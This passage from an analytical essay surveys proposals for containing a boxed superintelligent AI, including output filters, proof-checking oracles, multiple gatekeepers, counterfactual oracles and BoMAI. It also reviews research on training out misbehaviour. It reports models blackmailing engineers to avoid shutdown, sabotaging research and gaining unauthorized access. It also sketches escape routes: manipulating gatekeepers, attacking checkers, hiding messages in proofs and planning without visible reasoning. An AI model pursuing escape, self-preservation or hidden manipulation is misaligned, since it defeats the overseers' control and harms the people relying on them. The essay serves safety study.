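Operators who need more than a few bits could let the AI send longer answers and use a filter, such as a program or a group of people, to check each answer and stop the dangerous ones. A well-known argument from computer science seems to show that no program could do this reliably.

### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, which is the problem of finding a procedure that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

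Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that can't affect the outside world. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
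4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

For example, a program could test one number after another for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it found one. With a harmful instruction added at the end, the program is dangerous only if the hypothesis is false. Until November 2026, nobody could prove that the program was harmless.

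Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any such program. Judging whether it is safe would then mean judging whether arbitrary programs are safe, which no single procedure can do.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is more careful than its title suggests. It acknowledges that people make progress on other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers, so the most containment could achieve is a very small error rate. It also notes that billions of programs run every day without any proof that they are safe, but questions whether this record tells us much about superintelligence. Haider also argues from the halting problem, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence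 to safety requirements, which is more than a box needs to provide.

### Rejecting whatever the filter can't verify

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, objects that engineers care about particular programs rather than every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks confinement is unlikely to work, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

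The proof is about a control procedure that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but operators only need it to stop the harmful ones. A filter that rejects everything is safe, and so is one that accepts only what it can verify is harmless, although it will reject some harmless answers. The second filter would have refused to run the Riemann program until someone proved the hypothesis, and the delay would have harmed no one.

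Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that people waiting for a verdict might not know whether the procedure was still analysing the threat or had stopped. But operators can set a deadline and reject the output if no verdict has arrived by then.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter of this kind. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any that fails its check with a fixed, harmless one. The judge examines the output after the AI has produced it, so it doesn't have to predict what the AI will do. The filter works with any AI that is certain to finish running, which operators can ensure by stopping it after a set number of steps. But the guarantee covers only single outputs, so it may fail if the AI runs in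 a loop where each output affects what it does next.

Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the filter that judges whether a message is safe. The 40-character channel allows only a finite number of messages, so a correct list of the safe ones exists for any given reader and situation, despite Turing's undecidability proof. But nobody knows how to write that list. To judge a battery design, the filter would need to predict what will happen when engineers build it. To judge a plea for release, it would need an accurate model of the gatekeeper. An AI that searched for messages the filter would pass might find the ones the filter had misjudged.

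A filter is much more reliable when a computer can check that an answer is correct without using any facts about batteries or people. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss the idea of limiting an AI to such answers because they want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about a restricted design that he thought might be safe.

### The provability oracle

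Yudkowsky's Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. People write a theorem in a formal language and give it to a boxed AI, which tries to prove it. The proof goes to a checker, a simple program whose exact code the AI doesn't know. The checker outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof without anyone reading it.

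An imaginary conversation explains how the design came about. Alice keeps adding restrictions to an oracle, and Bob keeps finding ways around them, until Alice proposes sending proofs to a checker and destroying it with thermite after it has produced its one bit. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that it is useless.

The design might be safe because the AI can't obtain a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, as long as the checker has no flaws. A 1 therefore means that a proof exists, which was already settled when people chose the question. Yudkowsky and alexei's *Relevant limited AI* suggests that such an oracle may be "cognitively containable", meaning that people could list every kind of strategy open to it. Most of the fear of boxed superintelligence comes from cognitive uncontainability, where people can't make such a list.

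The AI could still choose to withhold a proof. A 0 might mean that the theorem has no proof, that the AI failed to find one, or that it withheld one to influence what people ask next. Writing the questions in advance would limit this influence. The AI might also convey information through how long it takes, so the operators should release every result at a fixed time.

Yudkowsky uses "useless" to mean that the oracle wouldn't get humanity safely past the arrival of more dangerous AI. He and alexei write that nobody has stated a plan for doing so using only knowledge of which theorems are provable. Meanwhile, other people would go on building less restricted systems. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says the hard part of his own research is thinking of the right theorems. An oracle could suggest some, but then it would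 have a wide channel again.

### Other answers that are easy to check

The same arrangement works for any problem whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a company wants to know whether a lorry can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 kilometres. The AI finds a route, and the checker adds up the distances and outputs a 1 if the total is under the limit.

The company would probably want the route as well. If it asked for any route under 2,000 kilometres, the AI could choose among many, and its choice could carry a message. One published proposal is to make a request that has only one correct answer, such as asking for whichever of those routes comes first in alphabetical order. The AI can then give that answer or none.

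Checking that a route is the alphabetically first suitable one is harder, because the checker has to know that no suitable route comes before it. An interactive proof can help with this by having the checker ask the AI a series of random questions that it can't predict. Similarly, someone who can't tell two wines apart can test a friend who says she can, by secretly swapping the glasses at random and asking her which is which. A friend who was guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

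Computer scientists have proved that a fairly weak checker can use this method on any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. One example is working out who wins a large board game if both players play perfectly. It isn't clear how much extra work the AI would need to do to answer the checker's questions.

This method improves on ordinary yes/no answers, which an oracle could slant to steer engineers toward one battery design out of a million. Here the question determines the answer, so asking more questions only gives the AI more chances to stay silent. But the method needs a problem with an exact mathematical definition, such as planning a delivery route, and "a battery that is safe to have in the house" has no such definition.

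### How useful checked mathematics was in 2026

AI progress in 2026 makes "useless" sound too strong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems, 63 per cent of which were fully solved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

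Computer-checked proofs also became much faster to produce. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

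Even Alice's example came true. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the computer-checked proof arrived with no paper to explain it. So at first, most mathematicians learned little more than that the hypothesis is true, which a provability oracle could also have told them. That is still worth knowing, because many other results depend on the hypothesis.

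Bob could reply that none of this saved the world. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of an earlier OpenAI result on the same subject as "none", because the algorithms it improves already have fast alternatives.

Software is a better candidate for practical use. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, then proved the code correct for every possible input. In April, de Moura described a new project to verify Signal, which protects the messages of more than 100 million people. Sarma and Hay (2017) suggested in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that mathematical oracles could be used to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. Verified software could make a box stronger, since some escape messages exploit flaws in the program that displays them.

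But nobody got these benefits from a single bit. Mathematicians want to read the proofs, and a 1 meaning "a correct compression program exists" would be useless without the program. So although the events of 2026 are strong evidence that easily checked questions can be useful, they are much weaker evidence for the version of the oracle that destroys its proofs. They also don't provide the plan that Yudkowsky said was missing.

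### What the checker guarantees

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, says that before people trust an AI-generated Lean proof, they should first make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, and the code often proved an intermediate result instead.

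Checking a proof written as code means running it, which can be risky. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. A boxed AI's proof might likewise contain code that attacks the checker, so the oracle can't be safer than the checker is.

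The remaining checks look for tampering and for faults in Lean itself. An AI could hide a changed definition or an extra axiom among millions of lines. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, has also had a bug, which its developers fixed within four hours. The Riemann proof passed every test. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the proof used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked long before. Dozens of people compiled the code, and one independently written kernel accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

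These checks can make people confident that the theorem is true, but not that the proof is safe to read. The exported Riemann proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, or about 490 billion bits, compared with 190 bits for a message through the 40-character channel. The checker accepts any of the many valid ways to write a long proof, so an AI could choose one for its effect on the reader. A provability oracle avoids this risk by destroying the proof before anyone reads it.

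Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was a good one to ask about. A true answer can be dangerous. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic had used Claude to discover weaknesses in cryptography, and a single bit confirming that someone can break a widely used cipher quickly would show attackers where to look. Sarma and Hay warn that an oracle might use hard-to-verify answers to carry out a plan its users don't notice. Proof-checking makes the answers easy to verify, but an AI that chooses what to prove can still influence what people work on next, so people have to choose the theorems themselves.

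### Several human gatekeepers

Most questions have no proof-checker, so people have to judge the answers. Whether several people are safer than one depends on how many must agree to release the AI. In the earlier example, if three independent gatekeepers each fell for one message in 10,000, only one in a trillion would work if all three had to agree, but about 3 in 10,000 would work if any one of them could release the AI, which is worse than having a single gatekeeper.

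Independence matters enormously when everyone must agree. Suppose that one in 100 of the messages that would fool any given gatekeeper would fool everybody. One message in a million then works on the whole group, however many people join it:

| Gatekeepers | All must agree, independent reactions | All must agree, shared weakness | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
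| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, but people do share weaknesses because they have similar brains, fears and hopes. Gatekeepers at one company probably also share training and beliefs. An AI that rehearsed its messages would tend to find these common weaknesses first. In the studies of digital twins, language models predicted people in general far better than they predicted how individuals differed.

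AI reviewers have the same problem. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three AI models and asks them to find mistakes. He writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that their objections often save him time, but that their agreement doesn't settle the matter because their errors aren't independent.

Gatekeepers can also influence each other. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's games, one commenter argued that a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to persuade than one person. Another replied that the AI could start with the most persuadable member, who would then try to persuade the rest. It would help if each gatekeeper read the answer and recorded a decision before talking to the others. Commenters also suggested hiding some of the gatekeepers from the AI and replacing anyone who showed signs of being persuaded.

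None of this removes a weakness that everyone shares. Programmers can write a second proof-checker from scratch in another language, so that it is unlikely to have the same bugs as the first, but operators can only choose people who differ in background and opinion.

The operators also need to consider what each gatekeeper can do alone. Three people may hold separate keys to the bunker, but if any of them can take a battery design to the engineers alone, the last column of the table applies to harmful designs. To prevent this, everyone would have to approve the use of an answer as well as the release of the AI. Even then, each additional reader adds someone who might break the rules.

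## Taking away the reason to escape

Narrow channels, proof-checkers and groups of gatekeepers are ways to stop an AI that is looking for an escape message. It might be better to build an AI that has no reason to look. If escaping brings the system nothing it wants, premise 3 is false, and the system would send an escape message only by accident, however many exist. In the earlier example, where each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true, lowering the chance of premise 3 alone to 10 per cent cuts the chance of escape from 59 per cent to about 7 per cent.

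### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Operators could always shut an oracle down before anyone reads its answer. It would then gain nothing by manipulating the reader, but it would gain nothing by being right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this with a design they call the counterfactual oracle:

1. A person asks for a number, such as how many batteries a factory will sell next year. Call the true number F.
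2. The oracle gives its answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw hides a small share of the answers, perhaps one in 100. Hiding an answer is called an erasure, or E.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the sales figures and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does anyone read the answer.

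The reward is I_E·S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for accuracy. An escape message can't increase this reward. If somebody reads the message, the reward is already fixed at zero, so persuading them doesn't change it. An erased message can't persuade anyone, and it gets a low score because it doesn't answer the question about batteries.

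S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is highest when the oracle reports the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. Suppose the oracle thinks the factory is equally likely to sell 100 or 200 batteries. If it answers 150, it will be off by 50 either way and score −2,500. If it answers 100, it will score either 0 or −10,000 with equal probability, for an average of −5,000. In general, the average penalty is the variance of F plus the squared distance between o and F's expected value. The oracle's choice of o affects only the second part, which is smallest when o equals the expected value.

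The oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rare doesn't change the best answer, because it scales down the expected reward for every answer equally. An answer that nobody reads can't influence sales, so the oracle also has no reason to make self-fulfilling predictions, which are a problem for the low-bandwidth oracle. Its answers can also be long, because operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores.

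### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people saw it, a company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

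The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the predictions people saw did not, because each company then made 30 per cent more than the oracle had predicted. The oracle's predictions were correct for a world where nobody saw them.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, since 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. It would have been right only by raising the company's profit, which is more worrying than the counterfactual oracle's error. That error is a consequence of avoiding this influence. The experiment illustrates the trade-off well, but it contained no escape message, and the network had no information about people it might have manipulated.

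### What the scoring system has to do

The oracle is useful only for questions that a machine can score without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that there is no use asking whether a medical treatment will work unless, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. The operators could ask how long an existing battery will last if a machine is going to test it anyway. But if they wanted a new battery design, the scoring system would have to build whatever the oracle sent before any human looked at it, which would give the oracle a much more direct route to the outside world than a screen.

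Operators also have to accept losing some answers. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which defeats the purpose of the design. Because only erased answers are scored, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers to learn from has to answer about 100,000 questions if one answer in 100 is erased.

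The more serious problem is tampering. After an erasure, only the scoring system reads the message, so a message that exploited a flaw in its software could earn a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the scoring system can't be manipulated. The random draw must be protected from manipulation too. With the squared-error rule, the best possible score is zero, which is also the reward when people read the answer. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore avoid every erasure and have no reason to be accurate.

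### Putting the reader in the box

A counterfactual oracle can't help with questions that need human judgement, such as whether a research proposal is promising. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that can help with them by locking the human operator in a sealed room with the computer.

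BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. An episode ends after a fixed time or when she presses the button that opens the door. If she leaves early, the computer records a reward of zero for every remaining step and then unlocks the door. BoMAI chooses its messages only to maximise its total reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after she leaves, and by then all of the episode's rewards have been recorded, so persuading her to release it would not increase that total.

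Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI would eventually be useful, collecting at least as much reward as a human mentor would. It keeps a collection of models of how the world might work and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes the mentor chooses its messages, and these episodes become rarer as BoMAI expects to learn less from them. When a critic asked in an online discussion why a human had to do the exploring, the reply was that an AI that explored out of curiosity might try killing everyone to check whether that brought a reward.

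Proving that BoMAI would be safe is harder, because it might form the wrong theory of where its reward comes from. It might suppose that its reward is whatever the operator types, or that it is the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen. But under the second theory, it could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number.

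The solution is to make BoMAI initially give less weight to theories like the second one. To predict BoMAI's reward, such a theory has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room. Cohen and colleagues therefore multiply a theory's initial weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it uses during an episode. If β is 1/2, a theory that needs 20 extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, plan only with theories in which outside events it has caused can't affect its current rewards.

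The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model with the loophole uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for the second. Among the better-performing programs on a public set of AI tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling something bigger takes more memory, but it is very different from comparing a room with the world.

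Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside a huge number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that developers will be able to copy its safety features into practical systems. The proof also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. That is plausible for a system that starts out ignorant, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on a large part of what people have written about the outside world before its first episode.

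Small design details also matter a great deal. An earlier version of the proposal penalised models for computing time instead of memory. A critic pointed out, and the proposal's defender conceded, that a model could avoid this penalty over an extremely large number of episodes by working out its predictions in advance and storing them in a table.

### Objections to the sealed room

Although BoMAI has no reason to escape, critics in the same discussion expected it to manipulate its operator into giving it the maximum reward, since that may be easier than solving her problem. One concluded that it would never solve a problem harder than manipulating her. BoMAI could also mislead her to keep her from leaving. If she described her symptoms and asked whether she needed emergency treatment, it would have a reason to say no even if she did need it, because its rewards would stop when she left.

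The operator might also leave the room with a new and very persuasive set of beliefs and spread them. Defenders replied that BoMAI would have chosen those beliefs for their effect on its reward, so a catastrophe outside would be an unlikely side effect. That is average-case rather than worst-case safety, but it is a real improvement on an AI that aims to cause a catastrophe. Defenders also suggested putting a second person behind a partition to watch the operator and end the episode if anything looked wrong. If that failed, they said, people could adjust the room and try again. A critic pointed out that every new attempt is another chance for BoMAI to hit on a form of manipulation that does lasting damage.

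Cohen and colleagues discuss two other problems. BoMAI might give wrong answers that sound convincing. They think the operator could recover from this by asking, in a later episode, for the best argument against the proposal. BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They think this threat would be weak, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

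The most basic objection is that an AI doesn't need a perfect box if it doesn't want to get out, and doesn't need to be safe if it can't get out. The reply in the discussion is that BoMAI lacks aims outside the room only if the room is secure. If it discovered an unknown physical effect that let it reach the outside world during an episode, it could use that effect to seize control of its own reward, and it would want to. Premise 3 is false in this design because of the walls, just as the counterfactual oracle's honesty depends on its scoring system. Both designs can prevent escape without relying on a strong-willed reader, but only if their machinery works perfectly.

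### Whether trained systems have the intended aims

Both designs also assume that the AI pursues the reward written down for it. Developers of language models can't write an aim directly into the system. They adjust a network until it behaves well in training, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training (training meant to give a model the values its developers intend) can adopt different values, depending on the documents they learned from beforehand. An oracle trained with the right reward formula might likewise end up pursuing a different aim.

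The best evidence on whether training can remove an unwanted aim comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

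| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma in the advice. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in separate audits, whereas training on dilemmas like the test improved the test results but not the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.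 Good test results could similarly mislead developers who train a boxed AI on escape scenarios and then test it on more of them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such training persisted through a later round of training by reward. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to make premise 3 false. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed their own training methods, which reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. The improvements carried over to a new benchmark and to models more than four times as large.

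Even a low rate of misbehaviour is a risk for a boxed AI, because the chance of at least one lapse grows with the number of dilemmas it faces. If a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of dilemmas, and each is independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 of them. Good behaviour may also depend on the role a model is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

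Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, is less optimistic about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some methods carried over and the most obvious one did not. But it suggests that success in preventing blackmail is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a box unlike anything in its training.

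A model's aims may also be getting harder to detect. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A system that planned its escape message silently would leave no written plan for developers to read. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

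In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Even a model with no wish for freedom might break out if that helped with its work, as in the example of the AI that only wants a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

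## How this differs from security against human attackers

Much of what companies have learned about keeping people out of their computers also applies to keeping an AI inside one. But ordinary security often fails, and the world copes because human attackers have limits that a boxed AI may not share.

### What ordinary security relies on

Most computer criminals want money. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries. Money was a motive in 98 per cent of the breaches at financial firms and 99 per cent of those in healthcare. A defence against thieves only has to make a break-in cost more than they expect to gain. The median ransom was $139,875, and 69 per cent of ransomware victims paid nothing, so few gangs would spend a million dollars getting into an ordinary company.

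A failed break-in can also set off an alarm, reveal the intruder's tools and lead the police to him. Fear of prison stops most people from trying.

Defenders can usually guess what an attacker will try, because both are human and earlier attackers have left plenty of examples. So far this is mostly true even of criminals who use AI. Verizon examined malicious software that criminals had developed with AI's help and found that the typical technique already had 55 known examples. Less than 2.5 per cent of the cases involved a technique with one known example or none.

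When a defence fails, people repair the damage. Banks refund stolen money, hospitals restore their files from backups and software companies publish fixes. But in 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that attackers were already known to be using, and the median fix took 43 days. Societies can tolerate this as long as each breach does limited harm.

Defenders against human attackers also accept that some people will always fall for a deceptive message. Human behaviour played a part in 62 per cent of the breaches. Many companies test their staff with fake phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a link. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives the median click rates in these tests as 1.4 per cent for email and 2 per cent for calls and text messages. The phone figure comes from only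 35 test campaigns, and Keepnet, which supplied data for it, sells such tests. Still, Keepnet plausibly attributes the difference to time, since someone reading an email can pause, reread it and ask a colleague, but someone on the phone has only seconds. An oracle that gives one written answer, which the gatekeeper can study for a week, is more like an email than a phone call.

At a click rate of 1.4 per cent, a criminal who emails 50 people has about an even chance that at least one of them will click. A boxed AI doesn't have this advantage if it has only one reader, who will grow more suspicious with each attempt. But it could tailor its message to her, whereas phishing emails are often the same for everyone. Releasing an AI is also a far bigger step than clicking a link. The click rate is therefore a reminder that some people will always be fooled, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how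 often a gatekeeper would be.

### How far the same defences work on a boxed AI

| Ordinary security relies on | Does this hold for a boxed AI? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with limited time and money | Partly | The operators pay for its computing and can limit it, but they may not be able to tell what it spends the time on. |
| Costly attempts | Only for live tries | Rehearsed tries cost nothing but computing time, and nobody sees them. |
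| Fear of punishment | Hardly | Nobody can jail an AI, and a threat to shut it down works only if its aims give it a reason to keep running. |
| Defenders who can imagine the attack | In simple domains | People can list every move in a simple game, but not everything a capable system might do with a long message to a person. |
| Repair after a breach | For weaker systems | Operators can shut down an escaped system if they can find it. A far more capable one might prevent that. |

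A thief who has spent a year failing to rob one bank will probably try another, because he has to make a living. A boxed AI has no other target and doesn't need an income, so it lacks the thief's reasons to move on. Developers also want models that keep working on hard problems, and the same persistence would help a model search for a way out.

Threatening to shut the system down could make things worse, because a system with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to hide whatever might lead to it. Punishment may work better on the company that runs the AI, since the company has money to lose and its managers can go to prison. That could lead the company to contain the system more securely, but it would not deter the system itself.

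The last row of the table matters most. A bank can lose money to a new kind of fraud, work out what happened and prevent a repeat. The same approach works for an AI that is only slightly dangerous. But if the first escape might be permanent, the operators have to make the box secure before they have seen it fail.

### What the operators control

An AI's operators have some advantages over it that no bank has over a burglar. They own the computer it runs on, so they can decide how long it runs, what it knows and when it answers. They can also switch it off on suspicion, without having to prove anything in court.

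Another advantage is that the operators can restore the oracle to a saved copy after every answer, so it forgets the gatekeeper and has to start again with the next question. A con artist would find it very hard to win someone's trust if he forgot each conversation when it ended. The operators can also run thousands of copies, offer some of them a fake way out and see which ones take it. This is a powerful test, but a system that suspects the exit is fake may ignore it and wait for a real one.

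Defenders can read an AI system's written reasoning and study its internal activity, which a bank cannot do with a human thief. They have less to read if the system plans without writing anything down.

Gatekeepers can also be much stricter about live attempts than a website, which has to tolerate failed logins because honest customers mistype their passwords. A gatekeeper has no customers to inconvenience, so she can end the session after one suspicious message, although she might lose some useful answers.

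All these advantages depend on somebody using them in time. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends designs that don't depend on people reacting quickly. He had once discussed how to stop an AI from improving itself too much overnight, while nobody was watching. When the other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess how fast it could happen. The system should measure its own progress and, if it passes a fixed limit, stop until a programmer approves. If the measurement works, the limit applies whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

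The same approach would suit an AI box. Its designers could require a person to approve each use of the AI's answers, instead of allowing it unless someone objects. The gatekeeper would then never have to act faster than the AI, but would still have to make the right decision.

### Strategies that nobody can list

Gatekeepers are at a greater disadvantage when they have to imagine what the AI might do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A beginner playing against the best chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows it won't knock the pieces over. For her, the program is uncontainable at chess but easily containable in the wider world. A boxed AI might be uncontainable in the wider world as well.

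An agent's actions are hard to predict when it is more intelligent than the person predicting them. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could have played at least as well as it did by making those moves. The result is much easier to predict, and a beginner can be fairly sure she will lose to Deep Blue even though she can't say how. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general point that people may be able to foresee what an agent will achieve without foreseeing what it will do. This is little help to a gatekeeper, who has to recognise the dangerous message when it appears on her screen.

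A system can also be unpredictable without being smarter than people. It might be worse than people at most things but search among possibilities they find hard to think about. If an AI makes silly mistakes, its operators still can't assume they could list every strategy open to it.

Simple domains limit even the cleverest player. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too. A narrow channel is meant to put the AI in a similar position. The provability oracle, which returns one bit about a theorem that people chose, comes closer to this than any other design discussed so far. Yudkowsky warns that every game takes place on a real object in a complicated world. The domain is only as simple as the rules of the game if the player can't affect anything else, which is why covert channels matter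 so much.

There is also a strong form, in which the agent's strategies rely on facts people don't know, so people couldn't recognise the strategies as good in advance. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone in the 11th century different ways to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but even a fully accurate sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't make sense to them, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas or how electricity could drive a compressor.

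A gatekeeper with a battery design could be in the same position as the person with the sketch. She could read every line and not realize that the device would do something besides store electricity. Adding more gatekeepers wouldn't help if none of them knew the relevant physics.

Testing would help more than reading. A medieval householder who got an air conditioner running would notice the cold air without understanding where it came from. Engineers could likewise build one battery in a sealed laboratory and measure what it did. But they would detect only the effects they measured, and building the battery already means acting on the AI's answer.

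Unknown facts are more worrying in some subjects than in others. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold by mixing chemicals. Nobody understands what a few pages of text can do to a person that well. This is a reason to send an AI's output to a proof-checker rather than a human reader when the question allows it.

### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

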